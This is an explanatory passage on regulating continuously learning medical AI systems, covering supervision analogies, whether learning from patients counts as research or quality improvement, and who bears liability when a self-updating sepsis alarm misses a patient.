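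Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, would treat a clinical AI system that keeps learning as a learning healthcare provider instead of a machine, and supervise it as senior physicians supervise trainees (Mitchell, 2024, *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*). Supervision would then continue for as long as the system learned, which suits a changing system better than a single approval.

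The comparison doesn't hold where supervision depends on asking for reasons. A supervisor would soon correct a trainee who thought asthma made pneumonia less dangerous. Hatherley and Sparrow recall a well-known model that learned to class asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low-risk from a true but misleading correlation in real records. A system that keeps learning could pick up such an error after its approval, and its supervisor might see only a lower risk score. Software is easier to supervise than a person in another respect, because a hospital can run the same test on it after every change, compare it with last year's version and restore that version if necessary.

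### Is learning from patients research?

In October 2024, the *American Journal of Bioethics* published several commentaries on whether a system's learning from patients counts as research on them. In the United States, research on people generally requires review by an ethics board and the patient's informed consent, unless the board waives consent. Federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

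People who want to classify continuous learning as research rely on three main premises:

- The first training of a medical model is research, and later training is the same process, so it should have the same status.
- The learning mostly serves other people. A patient whose record feeds the next update would usually have done just as well with a locked copy.
- The maker gains from every additional user, and may be tempted to press the system on patients with rare conditions because their data are especially useful.

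They make an exception for a device that learns from one person solely for that person's benefit. An insulin pump that adapts to its wearer would qualify, provided the maker did not use the results to improve other people's pumps. They also see a serious problem with pooled learning. In the shared-model example, patients at the unusual hospital would contribute data to a system that then served people like them worse.

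Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, reject that classification but accept that these systems need to be regulated in new ways. Another commentary, listed in the online catalogue ELSIhub, is titled "Not human subjects research, not research at all". Binkley, Meda and de Lara (2024), in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS*, ask whether such systems are research, quality improvement or both.

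The main alternative category is quality improvement, which covers a hospital's efforts to improve its own care, often without review by an ethics board. The case for using it is strongest when a copy of the system learns from one hospital's patients to serve that hospital, and weakest when a maker pools data to improve a product it sells everywhere.

The distinction between quality improvement and quality improvement research may be unsound. Fiscella, Tobin and colleagues, in *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research*, argue that neither of the usual tests, the rigour of the methods and the generality of the findings, is a sound way to tell them apart. They think the distinction may give people in improvement projects too little protection and people in improvement research too much. They want minimal oversight for projects with minimal risk. If oversight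 depended on risk, a sepsis alarm that retrains itself would need close review whether it was called improvement or research, and an app that learns when to send reminders would need much less.

Current American practice gives hospitals little guidance. The University of Utah's ethics board ruled that a project testing a machine-learning tool was quality improvement and didn't need the board's oversight, according to *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction*. The tool helped staff find cancer patients who might be eligible for hospital-level care at home. The ruling is only a loose precedent, because testing a tool is different from letting it learn. *Ethical Oversight of Quality Improvement and the Research-QI Boundary* draws on a randomised evaluation of a computerised sepsis alert and concludes that the federal rules are still ambiguous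 after their revision and discourage careful evaluation. A hospital could therefore face more paperwork if it studies a change to its alert carefully than if it just makes the change.

A useful question is whether the system changes a patient's care in order to learn. A hold-out group goes without predictions to provide data, and the phone apps described earlier sent some prompts at random for the same reason. Both look like research under any of these definitions. A system that only retrains on existing records does not change the care of the patients in those records. It can still harm later patients, and consent from the people who supplied the data does not protect them. An ethics board that reviewed only data collection would miss the harm that drift is most likely to cause.

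*Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 article, argues that hospitals have to keep research and care separate even when a system learns continuously. It adds that whether a system is locked is important information for patients who fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination.

### Who answers for an update that nobody chose?

Suppose a sepsis alarm retrains every night. Staff rescue many of the patients it flags, so the records make those patients look safe. The alarm then stops flagging similar patients, and one of them dies. Although no one chose that particular update, people chose to let the alarm update itself, to count rescued patients as healthy, and to use the updated alarm without checking it.

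In the European Union, the maker is the most exposed to liability. Under strict liability, a maker has to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the maker was not careless. According to Lee and colleagues, the Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends this to harm from software and from failed updates. A maker is more exposed if its records are too thin for a court to work out how a failure happened. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it was defective. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet had to apply it to a medical system that learns.

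American law relies more on ordinary claims for negligence and defective products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who decides on their care. This doctrine fits a learning system badly because a warning about the version released in January may not be true of the one running in March. Also, in the sepsis case, the doctor had no alert to accept or reject.

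To keep the doctor's role meaningful, Lee and colleagues propose requiring makers to show, before release and after any important update, that doctors can understand the basis and limits of the system's recommendations. Otherwise, they argue, doctors would endorse the output in name only.

Lee and colleagues also separate legal liability from the practical work of preventing harm. When a system fails, the hospital would detect the incident, the clinician would report it, the developer would look for the cause and the regulator would enforce the rules. When a system is updated, the developer would validate the update, the hospital would oversee its introduction and the clinician would handle communication. This is a proposal, and three of its six authors are affiliated with a company that provides data services for clinical trials. Lee and colleagues also assume that updates are planned, and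 they do not advocate autonomous real-time learning at the bedside. If an alarm changed after every patient, the hospital would have no time to oversee each change and nobody would have time to explain it.

The next table sorts the main positions by what they rest on.

| Position | Basis |
|---|---|
| The maker pays for harm from defective software, even if it was not careless | Law in the EU |
| The hospital has to help monitor the systems it adopts | Law in England and Wales; a proposal by Lee and colleagues more generally |
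| The doctor decides on the patient's care and can be liable for negligence | Law |
| The doctor should not answer for a change that nobody could have noticed | Moral argument, though a court may consider it when judging negligence |
| Patients should know that a system learns and how far it can change | Mostly moral argument, with some support from consent law when the system delivers treatment |
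| Each party should have duties that match what it controls | Moral argument |

The maker arguably bears most of the moral responsibility, because it chose the learning rule and could have known that rescued patients would distort what the system learned. Liley and colleagues published a proof of this in 2020. The hospital shares the responsibility if it switched learning on without monitoring the results. The doctor on duty controlled neither the learning rule nor the decision to switch learning on, but staff may have steered the system by choosing which data to enter. Hatherley and Sparrow expect some clinicians to try this, much as people manage what a streaming service recommends to them.

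None of this helps a family that cannot show what went wrong. To prove that the updates caused the missed alert, the family would need the version running that night, the patient's data as the system received them, and the approved version's score for those data. If the approved version would have flagged the patient and the live one did not, the updates caused the miss. If neither would have, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the original design. A hospital could make this comparison in minutes if it runs a frozen copy of the approved version and stores its scores, but it may never be able to if it overwrites each version with the next.
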